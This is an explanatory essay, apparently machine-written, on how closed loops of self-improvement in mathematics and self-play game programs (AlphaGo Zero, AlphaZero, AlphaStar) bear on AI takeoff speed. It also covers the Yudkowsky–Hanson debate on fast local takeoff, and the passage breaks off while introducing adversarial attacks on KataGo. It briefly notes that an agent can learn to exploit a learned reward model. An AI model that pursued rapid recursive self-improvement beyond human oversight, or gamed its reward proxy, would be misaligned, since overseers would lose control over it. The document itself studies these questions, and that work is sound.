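# What closed-loop intellectual progress in humans and games implies for AI takeoff

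## What a closed loop of progress is, and why it bears on AI takeoff

A closed loop of progress is a process that improves by learning from its own outputs, with little or no new information from outside. Steven Byrnes, a researcher in neuroscience and AI safety, gave an example in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (January 2025). A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens will come out knowing more mathematics, even though they received no new data and just had more time to think.

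This matters for AI because AI companies want AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. If that works, improvement might resemble the locked building, where thinking for longer is enough. Or it might resemble a drug trial, where even the best researchers have to wait for results from patients. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, depends heavily on which of the two AI research resembles.

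### Closure comes in degrees

No real process is perfectly closed. The mathematicians brought years of schooling into the building, along with open problems that other people had posed, and they presumably rely on others for food. These are external inputs, which include any starting knowledge, problems, feedback, observations, computing power or labour that enters the loop from outside. A loop can be closed to one kind of input and open to another. A chess program that trains against itself, such as AlphaZero, learns from the rules and their built-in test for checkmate without any human games, but it uses a great deal of computing power supplied from outside.

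*Leray in Edelbach*, by Sigmund, Michor and Sigmund, describes a real case close to Byrnes's building. Jean Leray, a French artillery lieutenant and prize-winning mathematician, was held in a German prisoner-of-war camp in Austria from 1940 to 1945. He was an expert in fluid dynamics but hid this from his captors. He turned to algebraic topology, which he thought unlikely to have military uses, and began the work that grew into sheaf theory and spectral sequences, now standard tools across much of pure mathematics.

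The camp was only partly cut off from outside ideas, though. Leray started from a first-rate education, including his own notes on a course by Élie Cartan. His former teacher sent him enough books for a small library, and the topologist Heinz Hopf sent reprints from neutral Switzerland. But the closely related work that Samuel Eilenberg and Norman Steenrod were doing at the same time did not reach him, so he had to build from scratch, and in a 1942 note he warned readers that he could not guarantee his results were original. The isolation also held his work back. Sigmund and colleagues cite the mathematician Armand Borel, who thought that Leray's results did not go drastically beyond the mainstream topology of the day, and that few of his original concepts survived without heavy modification. The spectacular applications came after his release, when Henri Cartan, Jean-Louis Koszul and Jean-Pierre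 Serre extended his ideas.

The same camp held geologists. They worked a few hours a day in an old kitchen, using stones from the prison yard as specimens. One of them, François Ellenberger, later added some rock from an escape tunnel. Imprisonment cut Leray off from his colleagues and journals, but it cut the geologists off from most of what they studied. So besides asking how closed a loop is, we have to ask which channel is closed and whether the field depends on it. Leray's case can't support much more than this, because historians remember him for succeeding and no one has counted the captive mathematicians who got nowhere.

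### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes argues that progress needs three ingredients, which are *generation* of new variants, *selection* of the ones that work better, and *open-ended accumulation*, in which new variation builds on what selection has kept. Biological evolution has all three, and so does science. People propose ideas, colleagues keep the ones that seem true or useful, and the next generation learns from textbooks that leave out the mistakes.

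Most of the difficulty is in selection, which varies widely in reliability. Chess and formal proof have a *verifier*, a check whose approval guarantees correctness by a fixed standard. Other fields have at best a *judge*, a human or learned assessor of quality that may be very good but gives no guarantee. Byrnes also distinguishes between judging an idea by new evidence from outside and judging it by internal discernment, a sense of whether it is plausible, consistent and in line with what is already known. Evolution uses only outside evidence, human mathematicians relied almost entirely on discernment for most of their history, and most fields mix the two.

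How closed a loop of research could be depends partly on how much new data it needs. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher whom Byrnes is answering, had suggested that one of the few routes to a fast takeoff would be for AI systems to gather new data very quickly, which makes measurement the bottleneck. Byrnes thinks this gets research badly wrong. He argues that in any field, some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, because good theory determines which measurements are worth taking and how to interpret them. He adds that a lot of useful data in published papers has been badly analysed. He gives no figures, but the general point is hard to deny. It is limited, though, because a scientist whose good judgement cut the measurements needed to a tenth would still have to make that tenth.

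Accumulation was the ingredient Byrnes thought AI lacked when he wrote. A language model could correct a mistake during a conversation, but the correction was lost when the conversation ended, whereas a person who recognizes a false belief can drop it permanently. He limited this claim to models that were public at the time and allowed that unreleased ones might already be different.

Byrnes took the point further in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), where he imagined sealing a "country of geniuses" in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to live in. He expects that whoever opened it would find whole new sciences and schools of philosophy. He thinks language models with frozen weights could not produce these, however much text they can process at once. In his view, such a model could not criticise or build on a science unlike anything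 in its training, even if given a textbook on it. This is his opinion, since nobody has run the experiment. It also doesn't cover systems that keep retraining themselves on what they find, which he set aside as a separate matter.

What would it take for accumulation to be truly open-ended? Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition that turns on an observer who studies a system's products and tries to predict the next ones. Write *E*(*t*, *T*) for the error the observer expects to make about the product of time *T*, having studied everything up to an earlier time *t*. The definition has two parts:

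- **Novelty.** For any fixed *t* and any later *T*, there is some still later *T*′ with *E*(*t*, *T*′) > *E*(*t*, *T*). An observer who stops studying will keep meeting things harder to predict than before.
- **Learnability.** Whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, *E*(*t*′, *T*) < *E*(*t*, *T*). More study always helps.

Television static fails on novelty, because once you have learned that it is uniform noise, there is nothing more to learn. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails on learnability, because seeing the earlier channels doesn't help you predict the next one. Human technology is both novel and learnable, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to our ability to compress knowledge until it fits in our collective memory. Byrnes's textbooks serve roughly the same purpose.

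The definition also allows for loops that are open-ended only for a while. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. The novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to limits in the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. They also count AlphaGo as open-ended, but only within Go, because self-play there will never produce a discovery in another field such as chemistry.

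### What a closed system needs in order to improve

Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind, one of Hughes's co-authors, approached the problem from the engineering side in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). The paper starts with a closed *system*, which has no inputs or outputs. The system contains an *agent*, which has inputs and outputs and changes over time. An *observer* outside the system assesses the agent's performance. If performance keeps rising, there is an improvement process, and it is *self-improvement* if the agent's own outputs shape what it later learns from.

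In Byrnes's building, the agent is the group of mathematicians, the system is the building and everything in it, and the observer is whoever examines the mathematicians at the end of the month.

Because the system is closed, the observer's judgments never reach the agent. The agent has to learn from a substitute inside the system, which Schaul calls a *proxy*, such as a reward function, a critic, or a store of recorded preferences. Its improvement therefore depends on how well the proxy matches what the observer wants. Schaul gives three conditions for the agent to keep improving.

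*Feedback* must stay aligned with the observer's standard for as long as the process runs. It must also carry enough information to learn from, so it can't be too sparse, noisy or late. *Coverage* means that the agent, which generates its own data, must keep generating it across the whole range of things the observer cares about. Good feedback doesn't guarantee coverage, because the agent may never produce the best answer even if a critic would rank it above every other. *Scale* means having enough computing power, memory and experience. Schaul treats scale as a practical worry that growing computing power may remove, and he sets it aside to ask what is possible in principle.

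Feedback is the condition that designers are most tempted to meet with input from outside the loop. Asking people which outputs they prefer gives aligned feedback more or less by definition, but it makes those people an external input. Training a model to imitate their preferences closes the loop, but the agent can learn to exploit that model, which also becomes less reliable as the agent's outputs drift away from the examples people rated. Schaul concluded in November 2024 that none of the training methods then in use for language models had good enough feedback for the purely self-contained learning he had in mind, though he was optimistic that such learning could be achieved. His position paper argues for the three conditions and reports no experiments.

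Schaul's sense of "closed" also allows designers to give a system a great deal at the start. In his example, a system searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its designers supply a proof checker and a collection of theorems and conjectures, and the system takes in nothing after that. Whether one calls such a loop self-sufficient depends on whether one counts what the designers supplied, and it seems better to count it when comparing cases.

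### How the two lists fit together

Selection and feedback are nearly the same requirement. Generation and coverage overlap, but Schaul's coverage condition is stricter, because a system can generate new variants forever that are all variations on one theme.

Accumulation is not one of Schaul's conditions, but it appears in his definitions, which separate the elements of an agent that learning changes permanently from the *transient* ones that disappear between episodes. In those terms, Byrnes's complaint about the language models of early 2025 was that their discoveries were held in the transient elements. Byrnes has no counterpart to Schaul's condition of scale, because his mathematicians never run short of paper. AI research needs chips and electricity instead, and the growth equations that economists apply to takeoff depend heavily on how much of both each further improvement requires.

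Byrnes and Schaul seem to disagree outright about whether discernment can improve without ground truth to correct it. Byrnes holds that it can, as happens when people spend years thinking about mathematics. Schaul holds that a learning agent can use feedback to correct its behaviour but cannot correct the feedback. Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as improvement in each case. Schaul is worried about drift away from what an outside observer wants. Mathematics limits that drift because a contradiction is a failure by anybody's standard, including the observer's, so a mathematician who gets better at spotting contradictions also gets better by the observer's standard. Where there is no such check, Schaul's worry remains, and Byrnes himself says that nothing comparable exists for telling good outcomes from bad ones.

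Neither list has a separate entry for *population diversity*, the variety among the players, researchers or models doing the searching. Schaul comes closest when he imagines a circle of philosophers deliberating undisturbed for millennia and suspects that they would get further than one person talking to themselves for as long. If he is right, variety among searchers is one of the main ways a loop keeps its coverage broad, so it deserves its own question. There are then four questions to ask about any case of closed-loop progress: what came in from outside, what separated good ideas from bad, how varied the searchers were, and how results accumulated.

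### Takeoff, and the inference under test

The idea that AI might improve itself in a loop is older than most of the field. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) considered a machine that could far outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good expected all later machines to come from ultraintelligent designers, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument gives a reason to expect a loop but not any particular speed, because it leaves out how much harder each improvement is than the last and how long each one takes to build and test.

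People have since argued about how fast takeoff would be, but they measure it over different periods, so two people can agree on every date and still disagree about whether takeoff was fast. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence, with "fast" meaning minutes to days and "slow" meaning decades or more. A report on takeoff speeds from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, starts much earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), and ends when it could automate 100%. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses a series of milestones, including the full automation of coding and, later, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

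Closed loops came into this dispute early. When AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go program of its line, having passed human level after three days of play against itself, Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took it as some evidence for his side of a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson over whether one AI project could suddenly outrun the rest of the world. One program in one game is thin support for a claim that broad. The reasoning behind it is still worth having in explicit form, because many people find it persuasive and each step can be checked against cases:

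1. Some closed loops have produced large and sustained gains.
2. Researchers can identify the features that made those loops work.
3. AI research, once AI systems do it, has the same features.
4. So automated AI research could improve AI quickly, without waiting for the rest of the world.

The self-play programs and the long history of human mathematics bear mainly on the first premise. Testing the second requires cases in which one feature was weak or missing: StarCraft and Go programs that trained against too narrow a range of opponents, small societies that lost contact with others and then lost skills, and theories of gravity, where reasoning achieved a lot but needed observations at certain points. The evidence on the third premise comes from AI systems that write proofs for a proof checker, language models that train on their own output, and agents that already do pieces of AI research.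 The third premise is the most open to doubt, because much of AI research has only judges and proxies rather than a verifier like the one in Go.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow, because it includes "quickly" and none of the premises concerns speed. Evolution has sustained its gains for billions of years, but slowly. Speed depends on how long each round of the loop takes (its generation time) and on whether each round makes the next one easier or harder. "Without waiting for the rest of the world" is a separate claim, since a fast loop can still depend on a steady outside supply of chips, data or human judgement.

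## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: learning by playing oneself

AlphaGo Zero comes about as close to a closed loop as anything people have built. It plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. AlphaGo, an earlier program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by playing itself. It beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and skipped the imitation. It started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, used nearly the same method for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

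### One round of the loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop in which a neural network and a search procedure improve each other. The network takes a board position *s* and outputs (**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*). Here **p** is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and *v* is an estimate of who will win, from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). The network's parameters, θ, are the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs. They start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless.

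Next comes Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead from the current position. For every move it plays, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations. Each one walks down the tree of positions examined so far, and at each position it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *k* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

Here *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of earlier simulations that tried move *a* from position *s*, and *N*(*s*) is the total for all moves from *s*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average of the network's estimates *v* for the positions those simulations reached, *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability the network gave the move, and *k* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. A likely move with few visits has a large second term, so the search tries it. As the move gets more visits, that term shrinks and the choice depends mainly on *Q*. When a simulation reaches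 a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and that estimate updates *Q* for each move along the path.

The program then plays a move, using search probabilities **π** that depend on how often the simulations tried each one:

π(*a*) = *N*(*s*, *a*)<sup>1/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *N*(*s*, *b*)<sup>1/τ</sup>

The sum runs over all legal moves *b*. For the first 30 moves of a training game τ equals 1, so the chance of playing a move is proportional to its visits. After that τ is close to 0, and the program plays the most-visited move. The same network plays both sides until the game ends and the rules give the result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. (AlphaZero adds 0 for a draw.)

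Finally, the program adjusts θ to reduce a loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs were from what the search and the game produced:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is the sum, over all moves, of the search probability times the logarithm of the network's probability, with the sign reversed. It is smallest when **p** matches **π**. The last term, with *c* set at 0.0001, penalises large parameters, which helps prevent the network from fitting quirks of particular games.

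In a made-up position with Black to move, the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.1, and it rates the position at *v* = 0.1, slightly good for Black. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 80 times, with an average value of 0.10, and B 10 times, with an average of 0.20. If *k* is 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17, and B scores 0.20 + 0.1 × 10/11, or about 0.29, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well and finishes with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, its search probability is 0.75. If Black then plays B and wins, *z* = 1, and training pushes the network's probability for B from 0.1 towards 0.75 and its estimate for the position from 0.1 towards 1. The result of a single game is a noisy estimate of the position's value, because White may have lost through a much later blunder, but the noise averages out over many similar positions.

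The search can also overturn a first preference in a real game. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) traces AlphaZero's search in one position from a chess match, from 100 simulations up to a million. The search explored advancing the c-pawn, but the program ended up advancing its d-pawn.

The loop works because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training teaches the network to guess those moves, so the next search starts from better guesses. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the gain in each round as small, but there were many rounds. The program generated games in batches of 25,000, and its first run produced 4.9 million games in three days. That is about 200 batches, or one every 22 minutes.

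### How strong the programs became

After 36 hours, that first run overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games and matched it against AlphaGo Master, a version that had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaZero played chess against Stockfish and shogi against Elmo, champion programs that relied on evaluation rules refined by human experts.

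| Program and game | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | AlphaGo as it beat Lee Sedol | Won 100 of 100 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | Won 89 of 100 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | Won 155 of 1,000, lost 6, drew the rest |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | Won 61% |

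AlphaZero reached similar strength in every independent training run, so the results don't seem to depend on one lucky run. Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. The larger version scored 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time. Without search, its network scored 3,055 by playing the move to which it gave the highest probability.

AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero trained quickly because DeepMind ran many games in parallel. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, using 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to play the training games and 16 second-generation ones to train the network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the work, reports 44 million training games for chess and 24 million for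 shogi. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. At 0.4 seconds a move and perhaps 200 moves a game, these would take about 12 years to play one after another, so DeepMind must have run roughly 1,500 games at once.

Human data helped at first and then became limiting. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. It started out stronger than the self-taught network and stayed better at predicting professionals' moves (54% correct against 49%). But the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours, so predicting experts' moves was a good proxy for playing well only up to a point.

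AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It also learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, long chains of forced captures that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

### What the loop received from outside

The training loop used no human games or advice, but the designers built in a good deal of other knowledge. They gave the program the exact rules of Go, which determine which moves are legal, what position follows each move, and who has won. The rules serve as a perfect simulator, which the search needs to work out what would happen after moves that nobody has played. The designers also matched the network to the board's grid. For AlphaGo Zero, they treated a Go position as equivalent to its rotations and reflections,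 which gave eight training examples for every position. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, since chess and shogi lack it.

The largest inputs were the chips and the algorithm. People wrote the algorithm, borrowed the network design from image recognition, and set the learning schedule. An automatic procedure tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run. Once training began, nobody intervened, and the system never changed its own algorithm.

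AlphaGo Zero's success depended on its algorithm as well as on the rules of Go. Two earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, also learned Go from self-play, with equally clear wins and losses, but reached only a weak amateur level. Silver and colleagues also measured the effect of some of their design changes by training different networks on one fixed set of games. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the older AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. Researchers made these changes themselves, outside the self-play loop. Self-play made AlphaGo Zero much better at Go but no better at designing Go programs, and takeoff depends on AI systems getting better at designing AI systems.

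Selection inside the loop relied on a verifier, the score at the end of the game. The network's estimate *v* is only a judge, used in place of the verifier in the middle of a game. It may be wrong, but the results of finished games keep correcting it. This correction meets Schaul's condition that feedback must stay aligned however long the process runs. AlphaGo Zero also tested each new version of the network in 400 games against the best version so far, which it replaced only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always trained on games from its latest network.

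Population diversity was low because each run had a single line of descent, which played itself. Its variety came from chance. The program chose early moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them. It also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, with a quarter of the total weight, so that any move might be tried. This was enough for superhuman play, although people later found odd strategies that beat self-trained Go programs.

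The program stored almost everything it learned in its network's parameters. It trained on just the latest 500,000 games, so whatever it had learned from its first million games survived only in those parameters.

### Human players with the same rules

Human Go always had the same verifier as self-play, along with far more varied players and knowledge accumulated through teachers, proverbs and books. If a perfect check on results were enough to keep a loop improving, professional play should have kept getting better.

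Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, tested this with more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move KataGo itself preferred. Their measure of decision quality is

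100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

with both win rates in percent. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the player scores 97. The study covers the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to have learned most from AI.

Move quality stayed nearly flat from 1950 to 2016, which surprised the researchers, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of superhuman programs in 2017. Shin and colleagues also found the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game in the database had contained. After 2016–17, this novel move tended to come earlier. Before then, novel moves scored about 0.6 points worse than familiar ones on average. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel ones by about 1.1, which almost closed the gap. These differences are small for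 one move, but they add up over the 30 or so moves each player makes in the first 60.

Memorizing the programs' moves can't fully explain the professionals' improvement. Shin and colleagues found that the improvement remained when they excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence never seen before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. The study doesn't establish whether AI caused the improvement, or how.

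The flat stretch also needs careful interpretation, because the analysis adjusts for who was playing and could therefore remove a steady difference between generations of players from the yearly trend. The data show most directly that, after this adjustment, professionals' opening decisions did not improve over the decades until after 2016.

The most likely reason players stopped improving despite perfect feedback is that the feedback arrives only once a game and doesn't show which of a hundred or more moves was at fault. Suppose a new opening move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. A player would need to try it in about 10,000 games to distinguish that gain from luck with reasonable confidence. AlphaGo Zero played that many games roughly every nine minutes. A professional who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, spread over every opening. People therefore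 had to choose openings by judgement and tradition, because wins and losses accumulated too slowly to correct them on fine points. If unfamiliar moves do worse on average, a professional who wants to win next week also has good reason to stick with familiar ones, whereas losing a game does no harm to a program playing itself.

Human players may even have discarded an improvement. Shin and colleagues noticed that the quality of the first ten moves rose and then fell slightly during the 1980s. They suggest, only as a possibility, that experts found better openings and then dropped them without appreciating their value.

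The rules stayed the same after 2016, but players could now study moves they would once have dismissed and use a program to estimate the likely result of any position. In closed-loop terms, the program was an external input. It evaluated positions very well, and so gave players information about single moves, while the verifier had given them information only about whole games.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

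In his debate with Hanson, which began in 2008, Yudkowsky expected takeoff to be fast and *local*, with a single project pulling ahead within weeks or hours. Hanson expected growth to spread across an economy of AI systems and firms that traded parts and knowledge.

Yudkowsky drew three lessons from AlphaGo Zero. First, the program didn't need centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it, although on his reading of Hanson that knowledge should have been a barrier to rapid gains. Second, one laboratory built the program with a simple design, without buying specialized components from other companies. Third, in about two years Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them, even though no program was redesigning itself. He granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system suited to self-play,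 but he pointed out that people had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days.

Hanson replied that he had never denied that a simple tool could be superhuman at a narrow task, as computers have long been at sorting lists. He was asking whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world over a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and he thought this would take complicated combinations of many tools. In his view, AlphaGo Zero was one more good tool and gave little evidence of how many more were needed. He conceded that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

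Hanson had the better argument on the narrow question of what AlphaGo Zero showed. The four TPUs Yudkowsky mentioned were the hardware the program used to play matches, and training took far more. DeepMind's researchers were also working on the programs throughout the two years of rapid progress. AlphaZero extended the result to three games, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, credits it as the first program to be both general and strong. But each game needed a separate training run, and all three have exact rules and no hidden information. DeepMind's own summary, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), acknowledged that AI systems of the time often failed at slightly modified versions of skills they had mastered.

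Yudkowsky's comparison with human players is harder to dismiss, and the Shin study strengthens it, since a lack of clear results can't explain the professionals' slow progress. But if the program's advantage came largely from playing millions of quick games with a perfect simulator, it should carry over only to fields where trials take little time and money and simulators are good.

Developments since 2017 have partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the predictions in their debate, counts AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky's low opinion of human knowledge. It counts language models such as GPT-4 as evidence against that opinion, because they learn from a significant fraction of everything people have written. The review doesn't pick a winner on that point, but it sides with Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that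 a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, whereas AI progress after 2012 relied on enormous growth in computing. The review also sides with Hanson on whether improvements would spread, because a better version of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, helps many projects at once. Some commenters disputed the review's related claim that AI systems can easily share what they have learned, pointing out that developers mostly retrain their models from scratch.

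Yudkowsky's side has done better on generality and timing, but so far not on locality. In 2017 Hanson thought that, at past rates of progress, AI with human-level breadth might take centuries. He expected an intricate assembly of tools, but single models of fairly simple design now write software, prove theorems and answer questions in almost any field. These gains have been fast and broad, but they have not yet left one project far ahead of everyone else, because several companies have such models at the same time and built them on human writing and very large supplies of chips.

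## StarCraft leagues and beatable Go programs: why varied opponents matter

AlphaZero always trained against its latest self, and in chess, shogi and Go that was enough to make it superhuman. But this method relies on the assumption that if version 10 beats version 9, and version 9 beat version 8, then version 10 should beat version 8 too. A game where this always holds is *transitive*. Many games are not, and in those a program that trains only against its latest self can keep winning without getting better.

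### Going in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, a program can keep beating its previous version without getting better overall. Suppose the first version always plays rock. The second learns to beat it by always playing paper, the third learns to play scissors, and the fourth learns to play rock. The fourth version is then the same as the first, even though each new version beat the one before it in every game.

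One remedy is *fictitious self-play*, where each new version trains against an equal mixture of all the earlier ones. Version 2 still learns paper. Version 3 trains against rock in half its games and paper in the other half. Paper wins half of these and draws the rest, while scissors wins half and loses the rest, so version 3 keeps playing paper. Version 4 faces one rock player and two paper players. Paper and scissors now do equally well, and if the program breaks ties by switching, version 4 plays scissors.

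| Version | Trained against the latest version only | Trained against all earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock |
| 2 | Paper | Paper |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors |
| 6 | Scissors | Scissors |
| 7 | Rock | Rock |

With fictitious self-play, each version still plays just one move, but the collection improves. After 12 versions, the collection has four rocks, five papers and three scissors. If a player draws one of these at random before each game, the best possible opponent comes out ahead by an average of only one win per 12 games, whereas anyone can beat version 1 every time. As the collection grows, the mixture approaches one third of each move, which no opponent can beat on average.

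*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) made the problem precise. Let φ(*v*, *w*) measure how well player *v* does against player *w*, with positive values for a win. A game is transitive if every player has a rating *f* such that φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). It is cyclic if every player's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses to others. The paper proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play is good at raising *f*, but on the cyclic part it can keep returning to the same strategies. In two highly cyclic games about dividing up limited resources, methods that trained against a population of players did far better than self-play.

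### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of what the other is doing. Many of its strategies beat one another in cycles. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind dealt with this when it built its program AlphaStar. DeepMind trained 12 agents together in a league and regularly saved frozen copies of them as further opponents, which produced almost 900 players in 44 days.

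Three of the 12 were *main agents*, meant to become strong all-round players, one for each of the game's three races. They played 35% of their games in ordinary self-play and 50% against past players of every kind. The other 15% were against past exploiters and old versions of the main agents that they could no longer beat. Three *main exploiters* trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses. Once a main exploiter had succeeded or run out of time, the system saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its starting point to look for another weakness. Six *league exploiters* trained against all past players to find strategies that no player in the league could beat.

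When an agent *A* trained against past players, it picked opponent *B* from a set of candidates with probability

*f*(*x*<sub>*B*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>*C*</sub>), where *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)<sup>*p*</sup>

Here *x*<sub>*B*</sub> is *A*'s chance of beating *B*, the sum runs over all candidates *C*, and a larger *p* puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Suppose *p* is 2 and *A* beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so *A* meets them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games. An opponent that *A* always beats gets a weight of zero. This weighting matters because a strong but rare counter-strategy would have little effect on training if *A* met hundreds of players equally often. Games against opponents that are far too strong are also wasted, so main exploiters and struggling main agents used *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*), which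 favours opponents near the agent's own level.

AlphaStar's final version ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the official game server and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. It played anonymously and played only 30 games with each race. As Vinyals and colleagues note, the matches therefore did not directly test whether people could learn to exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

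To find out which parts of the league mattered, they ran smaller experiments with one map and one race. Main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. They also compared ways of choosing opponents when there were no exploiters:

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Win rate against its most troublesome past version |
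|---|---|---|
| Latest self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Equal mixture of past versions | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted towards hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest self, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

An agent trained by pure self-play was almost as strong on average as one trained with the best mixture, but it tended to forget how to beat some of its earlier versions. Training only against past versions largely prevented this forgetting but slowed learning a great deal. So past opponents mostly made the agent more reliable, and the large gain in strength came from exploiters, which were designed to be different. In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter and around 200 among main agents alone.

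The league was far less closed than AlphaZero's training. Every agent first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, and this imitation alone put it above 84% of human players. League training then penalized agents for straying from human-like play and sometimes rewarded main agents for following a build order taken from a human game. In the smaller experiment, training without any human data produced an Elo rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent.

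Vinyals and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, and it is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of correct steps needed to use them well. Human games showed that the strategy existed. This data made an enormous difference at that scale, though a much longer run might have found the strategy without it. Selection was as reliable as in Go, since the rules determine the winner. Results accumulated in the agents' networks and in the frozen players, which kept old strategies available as opponents.

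### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Go looked much less exposed to this problem than StarCraft. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies, each beating the one before, with the first beating the last. But they expected such cycles to consist of weak strategies. They described a game as shaped like a spinning top, with skill as its height and the amount of cycling as its width. The top is wide at low to middling skill and narrows towards the highest levels, where skill decides nearly every game. Data from nine games fitted this shape. If so, a varied population of opponents matters for getting a program past the wide part, and cycles should pose little threat to a superhuman program.

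In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for a counterexample in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero, so its loop has the same verifier, the same low diversity and the same kind of memory in its network. However, its designers supplied some hand-made inputs, such as a marker for stones that an opponent can capture in a ladder.

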